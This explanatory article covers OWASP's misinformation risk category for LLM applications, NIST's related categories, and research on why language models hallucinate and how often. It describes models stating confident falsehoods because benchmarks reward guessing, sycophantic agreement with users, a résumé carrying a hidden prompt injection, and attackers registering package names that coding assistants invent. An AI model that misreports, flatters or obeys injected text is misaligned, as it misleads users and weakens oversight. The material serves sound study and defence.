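# LLM09 Misinformation: false and harmful output from language models as a risk category

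## What the misinformation category covers

LLM09, misinformation, is the ninth entry in the 2025 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks the main security risks of software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. The list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP uses "misinformation" to mean false or misleading output that looks credible. Examples include a customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy and a coding assistant that recommends a software package that does not exist.

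OWASP has given the category two names and two numbers since 2023, and has changed its scope with each new edition. Outside OWASP, people also use "misinformation" for things the 2025 entry barely covers, such as propaganda that someone deliberately generates with a model.

### Language models and the OWASP list

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model until it accurately predicts text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and other sources. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers train it to do so in the second stage, often called fine-tuning, with a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, which OWASP (2023) describes as inputs together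 with the outputs that the developer wants. This stage also includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon.

Most people use language models through applications. To build one, a company takes a model that someone else trained, adds standing instructions (the system prompt), and may connect it to a store of company documents. The company may also connect tools that let the model send messages or change files, and a model with such tools is called an agent. OWASP wrote its list for the developers, data scientists and security specialists who build these applications.

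Steve Wilson founded the list in the spring of 2023, as he recounts in O'Reilly's *Chapter 2. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. He had been collecting research on the security of language models and summarizing it with ChatGPT. He then gave ChatGPT a few entries from OWASP's older list for web applications and asked for a draft in the same format. The list grew from that draft, though a good deal of human work followed. By October 2023, nearly 500 experts had joined, and the team had written up 43 threats and narrowed them to ten by vote.

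OWASP's material is not legally binding, but Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for language model applications, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat it as a baseline. People copy entries into contracts and security questionnaires, so the exact wording matters more than it would in an ordinary white paper.

### The 2025 entry

OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* says the risk arises when models produce "false or misleading information that appears credible". OWASP calls this a core vulnerability and warns that it can lead to security breaches, reputational damage and legal liability. Obvious gibberish falls outside the definition because it does not appear credible. The definition does not depend on anyone's intent or on what the user asked for.

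OWASP discusses hallucination at greater length than the other causes of misinformation. A model hallucinates when it makes up content that seems accurate. OWASP says the model fills gaps in its training data from statistical patterns, without real understanding, so the answer sounds right but has no foundation. It only briefly mentions two other causes, biases in the training data and incomplete information, which deserve more attention. A user who believes a common error that the model repeated from its training text is just as wrong as one who believes something the model made up. Misinformation is therefore a broader category than hallucination, even by OWASP's own account.

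OWASP lists overreliance in the entry as a "related issue" that makes the damage worse. Overreliance means that users trust the output too much and do not check it.

OWASP sorts its examples into four types. Factual inaccuracies are wrong statements that lead users to bad decisions, as when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed travellers. Unsupported claims are assertions without any basis, such as the court cases ChatGPT invented. Misrepresentation of expertise occurs when a model gives a false impression of how well it understands a complex subject. Unsafe code generation occurs when a model suggests software libraries that are insecure or do not exist.

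The types overlap a lot. An invented court case is surely both a factual inaccuracy and an unsupported claim. The example for misrepresented expertise is the most instructive of the four because it involves too much hedging, whereas chatbots are usually pictured as too sure of themselves. OWASP describes chatbots that made health questions look more complicated than they are, suggesting uncertainty where there was none and leading users to think that unsupported treatments were still under debate. Unsafe code fits the definition less well. A model that recommends a real library with a security hole may not have stated anything false, but it misleads the developer by implying that the library is fit to use.

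In one of the two scenarios that close the entry, attackers question popular coding assistants to learn which non-existent package names they tend to suggest. The attackers then publish malicious packages under those names in public package repositories. When a developer follows the assistant's suggestion and installs one of these packages, the attackers can gain a back door into the developer's systems. They can do this without tampering with the model or entering the developer's conversation with it, because they only need to predict its mistakes.

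The other scenario has no attacker. A company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough, patients come to harm, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP still lists this under "Example Attack Scenarios", but says that poor oversight and an unreliable system were enough to cause the breakdown.

### From Overreliance to LLM07

In its first draft, dated July 2023, OWASP (2023) called the ninth risk Overreliance and warned that relying too much on models could lead to misinformation or inappropriate content. The draft thus treated overreliance as the fault and misinformation as its consequence. The full entry that followed, OWASP's *LLM09*, kept this view, describing harm that occurs when a model produces erroneous information in an authoritative manner and people or systems trust it without oversight or confirmation.

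The 2023 entry was also looser about what counts as bad output. OWASP wrote that models can generate content that is "factually incorrect, inappropriate or unsafe", and called this hallucination or confabulation. That definition is wrong because unsafe text can be accurate. The scenarios were broad too. In one, a model plagiarizes, which is a problem of copyright, not accuracy. In another, a malicious actor feeds misleading information to a model that a news organization relies on, and the organization then spreads disinformation.

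The 2025 edition, dated November 2024, made misinformation the risk itself and reduced overreliance, the category's old name, to an aggravating factor. Respan reads the new name as a shift in focus from the user's behaviour to the output. That reading is fair, since the old name made it easier for a company to blame the customer who failed to check than to accept that its product was at fault. The contrast is not total, because OWASP had already described systems designed without proper checks in 2023. OWASP also dropped the plagiarism, the newsroom scenario and the phrase about inappropriate or unsafe content, which left a narrower category about error. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre still describes overreliance as a separate vulnerability, in which people or systems treat a model's output as correct without appropriate checks.

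OWASP published the next edition on 3 August 2026. For the first time, it weighed a record of real incidents alongside its contributors' vote. Misinformation rose to seventh place and became LLM07:2026. LLM09 is now Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which covers flaws in the numerical indexes that let an application search documents by similarity of meaning. A reference to "LLM09" is therefore ambiguous without a year.

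The definition changed as well. As reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, misinformation now covers output that is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading, and credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or the action of an agent. Incompleteness had been a cause in 2025 and lack of support an example; both now stand in the definition. The larger change concerns who or what does the believing. In 2025 OWASP wrote about users who trust too much. In 2026 the party that trusts the output can be another piece of software. (The 2023 text, with its "people or systems", had already left room for this.)

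The spread of agents prompted the change. OWASP (2026) quoted Wilson in its announcement of the new edition on a move "from models that generate content to agents that can act autonomously". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that checks code for faults. It hallucinates a security hole and files a ticket marked critical, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the hole. Invicti, which sells security software, finds the 2025 framing too narrow for such cases. SecureFlag's *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's text that stays close to the new wording, gives an example in which a model is mistaken about the current state of a record, the next step in the workflow treats the mistake as fact, and the system pays out an unauthorized refund.

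Because false output can also harm software, the misinformation category overlaps with other entries on the list. Improper Output Handling, now tenth, covers applications that pass model output to other components without proper validation, such as when a browser runs it as code. According to Respan, OWASP separates the two by placing unsafe use of output under that entry and incorrect output under misinformation. OWASP also moved insecure code from coding assistants into Improper Output Handling, which resolves its awkward fit under misinformation in 2025. SecureFlag still lists invented packages under misinformation, however. It also includes falsehoods that an attacker induces with ordinary-looking claims, but leaves prompt injection and data poisoning techniques to their own entries.

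### Falsehood and intent

Two questions separate most of the notions in play. Is the content false, or at least misleading? And did anyone mean to deceive?

OWASP uses "misinformation" to mean false or misleading content that appears credible, whatever the intent behind it. The term includes disinformation, which someone produces or spreads to deceive. It also includes hallucinations, which are plausible but unintended falsehoods that a model produces when no one asked for a falsehood.

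Some writers reserve "misinformation" for honest error and contrast it with disinformation, which is meant to deceive. A wider usage that covers both is more convenient for language model output, because the same sentence can be either one depending on the intent of the person sharing it, and the text alone does not reveal that intent. Suppose a model invents a statistic about vaccine injuries in answer to an honest question, which is a hallucination. If the user believes the figure and posts it, the post is misinformation in the narrow sense, since nobody meant to deceive. If someone who knows the figure is false posts it to frighten people, the post is disinformation.

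In the package scenario, nobody wanted the coding assistant to invent a name, but the attackers planned their attack around that existing error. A classification scheme with a single field for intent will misclassify this case because it can't record that the harm was intended but the falsehood wasn't.

Other terms describe how an output came about or what people did with it afterwards, and they settle neither question. A jailbreak is any means by which a user gets a model to produce content, true or false, that its safety training was meant to make it refuse. Prompt injection is input, often hidden in a document or web page, that makes a model act against the intentions of the application's developer. The two overlap, and in 2023 OWASP used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection, in which a user overwrites or reveals the system prompt. But prompt injection doesn't have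 to defeat safety training, and the user may be its victim. In one of OWASP's examples, a job applicant hides an instruction in a résumé, a recruiter asks a model to assess the candidate, and the model reports that the candidate is excellent. This isn't a jailbreak, because models don't refuse to praise job applicants, but the recruiter now has a misleading assessment that looks credible. OWASP classifies the case as prompt injection because of its cause, though its result would count as misinformation.

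Overreliance is trusting a model's output more than its accuracy warrants and not checking it. The term describes the user's behavior, so overreliance can occur even when the output happens to be correct. A careful user can also catch the model's errors.

### How NIST divides the same ground

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists twelve risks in the generative AI profile (AI 600-1) of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). OWASP's single entry falls mainly under two of them.

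One risk NIST lists is confabulation, in which a system generates erroneous or false content and presents it confidently. NIST prefers this word to "hallucination", and notes that some commenters objected to the more familiar terms because they attribute human characteristics to machines. NIST's definition is also wider than the usual sense of hallucination, because it includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the system generated earlier in the same context. A summary that adds a detail missing from the original document would count, even if the detail were true.

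The other is information integrity, which concerns the effect of easily generated text and images on the exchange of information in society. NIST separates misinformation, which people produce or spread unintentionally, from disinformation, where an actor has the explicit intent to deceive or cause harm. It therefore uses "misinformation" in the narrower sense. Its example is a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which went viral and briefly pushed down the stock market.

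In a footnote, NIST suggests one way of grouping the twelve risks, which places confabulation with technical malfunctions and information integrity with misuse by humans. The two are less separate in the main text, where NIST writes that unintentional misinformation is a particular danger when it stems from confabulation. A malfunction therefore contributes directly to what the footnote calls misuse. NIST acknowledges in the footnote that some risks cut across the groups.

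The NIST profile puts the remaining concepts in separate categories, with over-reliance under "Human-AI Configuration", jailbreaking under dangerous, violent or hateful content, and prompt injection under information security. NIST's division is more useful for working out what went wrong and who should deal with it, since making a model more accurate and stopping a propagandist are different jobs. OWASP's grouping suits the operator of an application, who may be liable for a false answer whatever caused it.

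### Hard cases

Definitions like these are harder to apply than they look. The table gives the most natural reading of six awkward cases under each of the two schemes.

| Case | False? | Intent to deceive? | OWASP, 2025 | NIST, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but outdated answer | Yes, by now | No | Included | Confabulation |
| True statement, misleading emphasis | No | Sometimes | Included | Information integrity |
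| Fiction that a reader takes as fact | Yes, if read as fact | Not by the first user | Doubtful | Information integrity |
| Jailbroken answer, dangerous because true | No | No | Excluded | Dangerous content |
| Jailbroken answer, dangerous because wrong | Yes | No | Included by its wording only | Confabulation and dangerous content |
| Falsehood that a user orders in order to deceive | Yes | Yes | Included by its wording only | Information integrity |

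The OWASP list itself provides an example of an outdated answer. A model whose training data ends in early 2026 may well say that the current LLM09 is "Misinformation", which was correct until August. The answer is now false but still credible, and OWASP's "incomplete information" describes the cause. "Hallucination" is a poor name for the error because the model made nothing up. The answer would have stayed true if the model had written "LLM09:2025". NIST makes a similar point when it includes reasonable expectations about when validity may expire among the characteristics of trustworthy information.

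Misleading emphasis is a harder case because there is no false sentence to correct. A model might report that researchers have studied a certain herb as a treatment for cancer, but omit that the studies found no benefit. OWASP's word "misleading" covers this, and the 2026 wording, which includes "incomplete", covers it more clearly. NIST's definition of confabulation, which refers to erroneous or false content, does not clearly cover it. Including such cases makes the category vaguer, because whether an emphasis misleads depends on what a reader is likely to infer. Two honest fact-checkers can disagree about that in a way they could not about an invented court case.

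Fiction is hard to classify because people may later read it out of context. Suppose a user asks for a short story in which a scientist discovers that tap water causes memory loss. The user knows it is fiction, but somebody later copies the scientist's speech into a social-media post without the story around it. The model did not produce false information that appears credible when it wrote the story, since the story was not presented as fact, but to someone who reads the post it plainly looks as though it did. The 2025 entry gives no direct guidance, though its examples all involve answers that the first user had reason to take as true. NIST's account of information integrity is more helpful here because it expressly includes content that may not distinguish fact from fiction.

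A jailbreak that yields accurate instructions for making a poison does not produce misinformation. The instructions are true, which is what makes them dangerous. OWASP's loosely worded 2023 reference to unsafe content might have covered them, but its 2025 definition does not. They fit only in a broader category of "false or harmful output", which combines two problems whose remedies can conflict. Making a model more accurate reduces misinformation but also makes the poison instructions more reliable.

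Suppose a user jailbreaks a model to learn how much of a drug is safe to take, and the model gives a figure that is far too high. The user wanted a true answer and got a plausible false one, so this is an ordinary hallucination, even though it followed a jailbreak. OWASP's definition covers the case because it sets no condition on how the output came about. But the 2025 entry does not mention jailbreaks, and none of its causes, examples or scenarios involves one, so discussing such answers under LLM09 relies on the wording of the definition alone.

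The same applies even more strongly to falsehoods that users request. A fake news report generated at a user's request, with or without a jailbreak, fits the definition because it is false and may look very credible. But the rest of the entry is about error: gaps in the training data, missing information, and users who forget to check. The person who requested the fake report has no reason to check it, because the model did what they asked. The report deceives other readers, who may never have used the application.

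## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

A user's request explains why a model writes a fake news report, but hallucinations need another explanation because nobody asks for them. OWASP points to gaps in the training data, but those gaps don't explain why the model makes up an answer instead of responding "I don't know."

In November 2025 four researchers, three of them current or former OpenAI employees, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots answered "I don't know". Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), opens with this example and offers a two-part theory. First, pretraining produces errors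 about facts that follow no pattern, even when the training text contains no errors. Second, developers select and tune their models with tests that reward guessing, so later training does not remove these errors.

### From judging statements to generating them

The first part of the theory rests on a comparison with a simpler task, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. The task is to label each statement in a large set of plausible statements as valid or as an error. Half of the statements are true and come from the training text, and the other half are falsehoods picked at random. The task is easy where the truth follows a pattern. For example, a program that has learned English spelling will accept "Greetings" and reject "Greatings". The task is hopeless for strangers' birthdays, because nothing about a date marks it as the right one.

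No developer has to give a language model this test, but any model can take it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so we can read a high probability as "valid" and a low one as "error". Kalai and colleagues set the dividing line at one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. They then prove that a model which does badly at this labelling task must also generate errors:

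err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | The valid texts, including honest statements of ignorance |
| E | The plausible texts that contain at least one falsehood |
| err | The probability that a text generated by the model belongs to E |
| err_iiv | The share of the mixed pile that the model labels wrongly |
| δ | The gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the dividing line and the total probability of those same texts in the training distribution |

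The vertical bars stand for the number of texts in a set, so |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid texts to erroneous ones.

The model can mislabel a text in two ways. The first is to put a falsehood above the line, which means the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The same falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

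Suppose the model puts some truths below the line, and these make up 30% of the training text. They are 15% of the pile, since the pile is half falsehoods. If δ is zero, the model also gives 30% of its own probability to texts below the line. The truths there can account for very little of it, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must go to falsehoods, so the model's rate of falsehoods is again about twice the labelling error of 15%.

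For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since every person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The term δ measures a weak form of calibration, which is how closely stated or implied confidence matches the frequency of being right. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it consists of finding changes that improve the model's predictions of the training text. If the model gave the texts above the line too much probability in total, scaling all their probabilities down a little would be one such change.

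Models that never err are a good check on the formula. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, covers three. A perfect copy of the training distribution labels almost everything correctly, so the bound is zero or below. A model that always answers "I don't know" rejects nearly every true statement, but it is also badly calibrated, and its large δ cancels the large err_iiv. The third model recites valid training statements at random. Horokh and Rizzo assume that it has all the valid statements, in which case it labels everything correctly. With a realistic, incomplete collection, it would reject every true statement it had never seen, but δ would then equal the probability of those missing statements, and the bound would again be zero or below.

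So the theorem shows that a language model must hallucinate if it is well calibrated and cannot distinguish the true statements in some domain from the false ones. It does not show that every language model must hallucinate.

### The birthday example

To see how many errors to expect, suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. Kalai and colleagues call these one-off facts singletons, so the singleton rate here is 20%.

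The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate, devised by Alan Turing, of the chance that the next observation will be something new. In the example, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people who were not in the model's training data. The model may have memorized every birthday in that data, including those that appeared only once. For the new people, it has learned only that such sentences end in a date, so it supplies one and is right once in 365 times. That gives an overall error rate of just over 19.9%.

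Kalai and colleagues' approximate rule is that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts before any further training. The exact theorem subtracts a few corrections from that figure. With 100 million statements, these are about 0.5 percentage points for the two valid responses to each question, 1.5 points for sampling error, and δ. That leaves a floor of about 18%, less δ, which holds with a probability of at least 99%. With only a million statements, the sampling correction alone would be nearly 12 points, so the rule is of little use for small collections. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes a calibrated learner that memorizes what it has seen and guesses at random otherwise. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate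 (the share of facts that appear only once), so the floor could not be much higher.

Adding plenty of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for it. A calibrated model abstains as often as the people who wrote its training text did, and people who write down a birthday usually know it, as an obituary writer does. The model therefore learns to write like someone who knows, whether or not it has the information. I think this is the paper's most useful idea for explaining why hallucinations sound so confident.

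OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) draws an analogy with pet photographs. Given enough labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, no program, however advanced, could learn to predict them.

The singleton rule covers only one family of errors. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which is consistent with the rule because capitals appear repeatedly in the training text. But books and articles also tend to appear many times, and invented references are still a well-known kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be poorly suited to such facts and less reliable than a plain database of titles.

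*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint version of the same work (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), gives a clearer example of poor fit. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models process text in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. V3's error did not come from missing a fact, such as a person's birthday. Models also repeat errors from their training text, a cause the theorem leaves out by assuming error-free text.

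### Why later training leaves the fault in place

This analysis applies to pretrained models, which hardly anyone uses directly. Later training can break the link between calibration and error. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. When δ, the measure of miscalibration, is large, the bound no longer implies that a model must hallucinate, so hallucinations that persist must have another cause.

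Kalai and colleagues blame confident falsehoods on the way developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess that is 30% likely to be right earns 0.3 points on average, so a model scores higher by guessing than by admitting ignorance. This is true even when the chance of being right is very low, such as the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a stranger's birthday.

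If wrong answers carry a penalty of 1 point, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average. With a penalty of 3 points, it scores 0.3 − (0.7 × 3) = −1.8.

In general, if c is the chance of being right and L is the penalty for being wrong, a guess beats abstention when c − (1 − c)L > 0, or equivalently when c > L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues call the threshold L/(1 + L) t.

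| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Average score of a 30% guess | Guess only if the chance of being right exceeds (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

(The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.)

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Even WildBench may favor guessing over admitting uncertainty, because an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" answer with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

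The effect on rankings can be large. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would give average scores of about −0.56 for o4-mini and −0.05 for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models to guess whenever they were unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, which indicates that its lower accuracy on the ordinary test came from abstaining.

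*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of linked facts, provides a similar comparison between two small models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80% of the people and things in the test correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%. The two models knew about the same amount, and nearly all of the difference in their hallucination rates came from how often they declined to answer.

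These comparisons also count somewhat against the theory. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most of SimpleQA, which lowered its accuracy score, so leaderboards evidently don't determine what developers do. They do penalize models for abstaining, which is a weaker claim but still an important one.

### Training on human approval

Developers grade language models with human feedback as well as benchmarks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that this second model rates highly. The language model therefore learns to give answers that people approve of, which may not be correct.

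The evidence on training models with human ratings is mixed. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues list it among the techniques that have reduced hallucination, and say it has helped with conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which raters have a good chance of recognizing. But a rater choosing between an invented date and "I don't know" often can't tell that the date is wrong, and the date looks more helpful. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that both people and the models trained on their preferences sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view over a correct one. The study concerned agreement with the user, not invented facts, so it only indirectly supports the worry that raters favor invented answers. Nobody seems to have measured how much hallucination comes from human approval and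 how much from accuracy tests.

### An experiment with open scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should include their scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A question might come with a note that a wrong answer loses one point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Tests usually have a closed rubric, where the model sees the question but not the scoring rule.

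In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. In that method the model answers each question twice, and the same model then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the first answer stands. If they don't, the output is "I don't know". The idea is that a remembered fact stays the same from one attempt to the next, while an invented one tends to change. (DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday, gave three different dates, all wrong.)

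The table shows the average score per question, without the method and then with it.

| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
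| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is plain accuracy, which the method lowers for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. That share fell from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see GPT-5 get seven points worse and miss that the method removed two thirds of its false answers.

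With an open rubric, the method improved every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9. At these higher penalties, all four models scored below zero without the method. They would have scored higher by never answering, even though the question stated the penalty for a mistake.

In the "open, no penalty" column, the researchers used a different method, because abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty. The model picked the better of its two answers, so the small gains in that column don't come from admitting ignorance. The abstention method also scores higher under a closed rubric with a penalty of 1, which suggests that the penalty matters more than the openness. An open rubric also lets one model adapt to different stakes. Stating the rule in the question was enough to raise GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18.

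Kalai and colleagues showed that different scoring would favour a more cautious system. They did not train any models, so they did not show that developers who adopted such scoring would get models that hallucinate less in ordinary use. They also acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

If better incentives can reduce hallucination, could they eliminate it? Several authors have argued from the theory of computation that nothing can. The best-known proof comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. It depends on five premises:

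1. A language model is a computable function that returns an output for every input.
2. Every input has exactly one correct output.
3. Any other output is a hallucination.
4. The rule that fixes the correct outputs may be any computable function.
5. This formal world is part of the real world, so a limit on models in the first is a limit in the second.

The proof uses diagonalization, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We list all the models in some family, including each model at every stage of its training, and we list all possible questions. We then define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on. This gives a computable set of correct answers on which every model in the list makes at least one mistake. If we instead define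 the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model makes infinitely many mistakes. Bigger models and better training data don't help, because the resulting models are already on the list.

The mathematics is sound, but premise 3 is a poor definition of hallucination because it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) rejects the definition for this reason, but still argues that hallucination is inevitable for a model that has to deal with an open-ended world. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the general claim: a system that connects a calculator to a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates.

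Xu and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, but that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". This claim depends on premise 4. A calculator answers sums that nobody has typed in before, and those answers are wrong in a formal world with different arithmetic, but that is no reason to distrust a calculator in this world. Many chatbots now get information from outside sources, such as search engines and databases, and Xu and colleagues say that their main theorem does not apply to such models.

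A second argument uses a real problem instead of an invented world. The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever, and Turing proved that no program can solve it. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that any model which answers every such question with a yes or a no must be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong only finitely often, we could correct those cases with a lookup table, and the model and table together would solve the halting problem.

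But their model can only answer yes or no. If it can also abstain, the same reasoning shows only that a model that is never wrong must abstain infinitely often. A model that always abstains gives no false answers, but it is useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines the remaining trade-off between avoiding false answers and guaranteeing an answer to a large range of questions.

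A model can hallucinate on infinitely many questions and still almost never do so in practice. If it failed only on questions longer than a million words, for example, hardly any user would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a version of Xu's theorem but also prove that a suitable algorithm and enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm rather than a limit from computability theory.

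That claim depends on having enough training data. In the birthday example the data are not enough, and for many obscure facts they never will be. The proofs establish that no model can answer everything and always be right, but not that a model must state a falsehood when it doesn't know the answer.

### Whether models can recognize what they know

Abstention is a good reply only if a model has some way to tell when to abstain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal to OpenAI's account, argues that models have no such way because nothing inside a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) corresponds to not knowing. According to the paper, rare and missing facts both register as weak statistical signals, and "I don't know" is just a phrase the model has learned to produce in contexts like those where it appeared in the training data.

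The open-rubric experiment gives some reason to doubt this. When the question stated a penalty of 1, all four models scored higher, even without the double-checking method. Their scores were already positive, so abstaining on random questions would have lowered them towards zero. The models must have abstained mostly on questions they would otherwise have got wrong, unless the instruction also made their answers more accurate. Whatever guided their abstentions was better than chance but imperfect, since their scores were negative at higher penalties.

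Researchers have also looked for such a signal directly in the numerical activity inside models. In 2024, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Do I Know This Entity?* that Google's Gemma 2 models contain internal features that respond to whether a name is familiar. Some were active for athletes or films the model could recall facts about, and others for names it did not recognize. By altering this activity, the researchers could make a model refuse to answer questions about people it knew, or make it invent details about people it did not. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the features affect what the model does.

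*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a familiar name activates features that suppress this default, and the model answers. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated those features for a made-up person, the model invented facts about him.

This suggests how some hallucinations come about. A familiar name can switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact the user wants. For example, a model may recognize a researcher's name but not know the titles of her papers, and so invent one when asked. These studies cover a few models and mostly simple questions about named people and things, so this explanation may not apply to every hallucination. They are still good evidence that at least some models have an internal signal of when they don't know something.

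They also fit the incentive account fairly well. A model can have a usable but unreliable signal of whether it has the relevant knowledge, and training can determine how strong that signal must be before the model answers. Partial knowledge is the difficult case. OpenAI points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply report this when asked a question in the language, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer would be.

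## How often current models hallucinate

How often a model hallucinates depends on the questions, whether the model can look things up, and how the tester counts hallucinations. The counting method alone can make a large difference. On one leading test in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, but its hallucination rate for the same set of answers was about 57%.

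### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched the AA-Omniscience test in November 2025. Its questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software, and each has one short, exact answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the energy content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. Another model grades the replies, and it would mark "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty as not attempted.

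The models get no search engine or other tools, so the test measures what they can recall. The instructions tell them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

Artificial Analysis reports three measures. In the formulas below, c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers.

| Measure | Formula | Claude Fable 5.2 |
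|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) | 79% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | 67 |
| Hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | about 57% |

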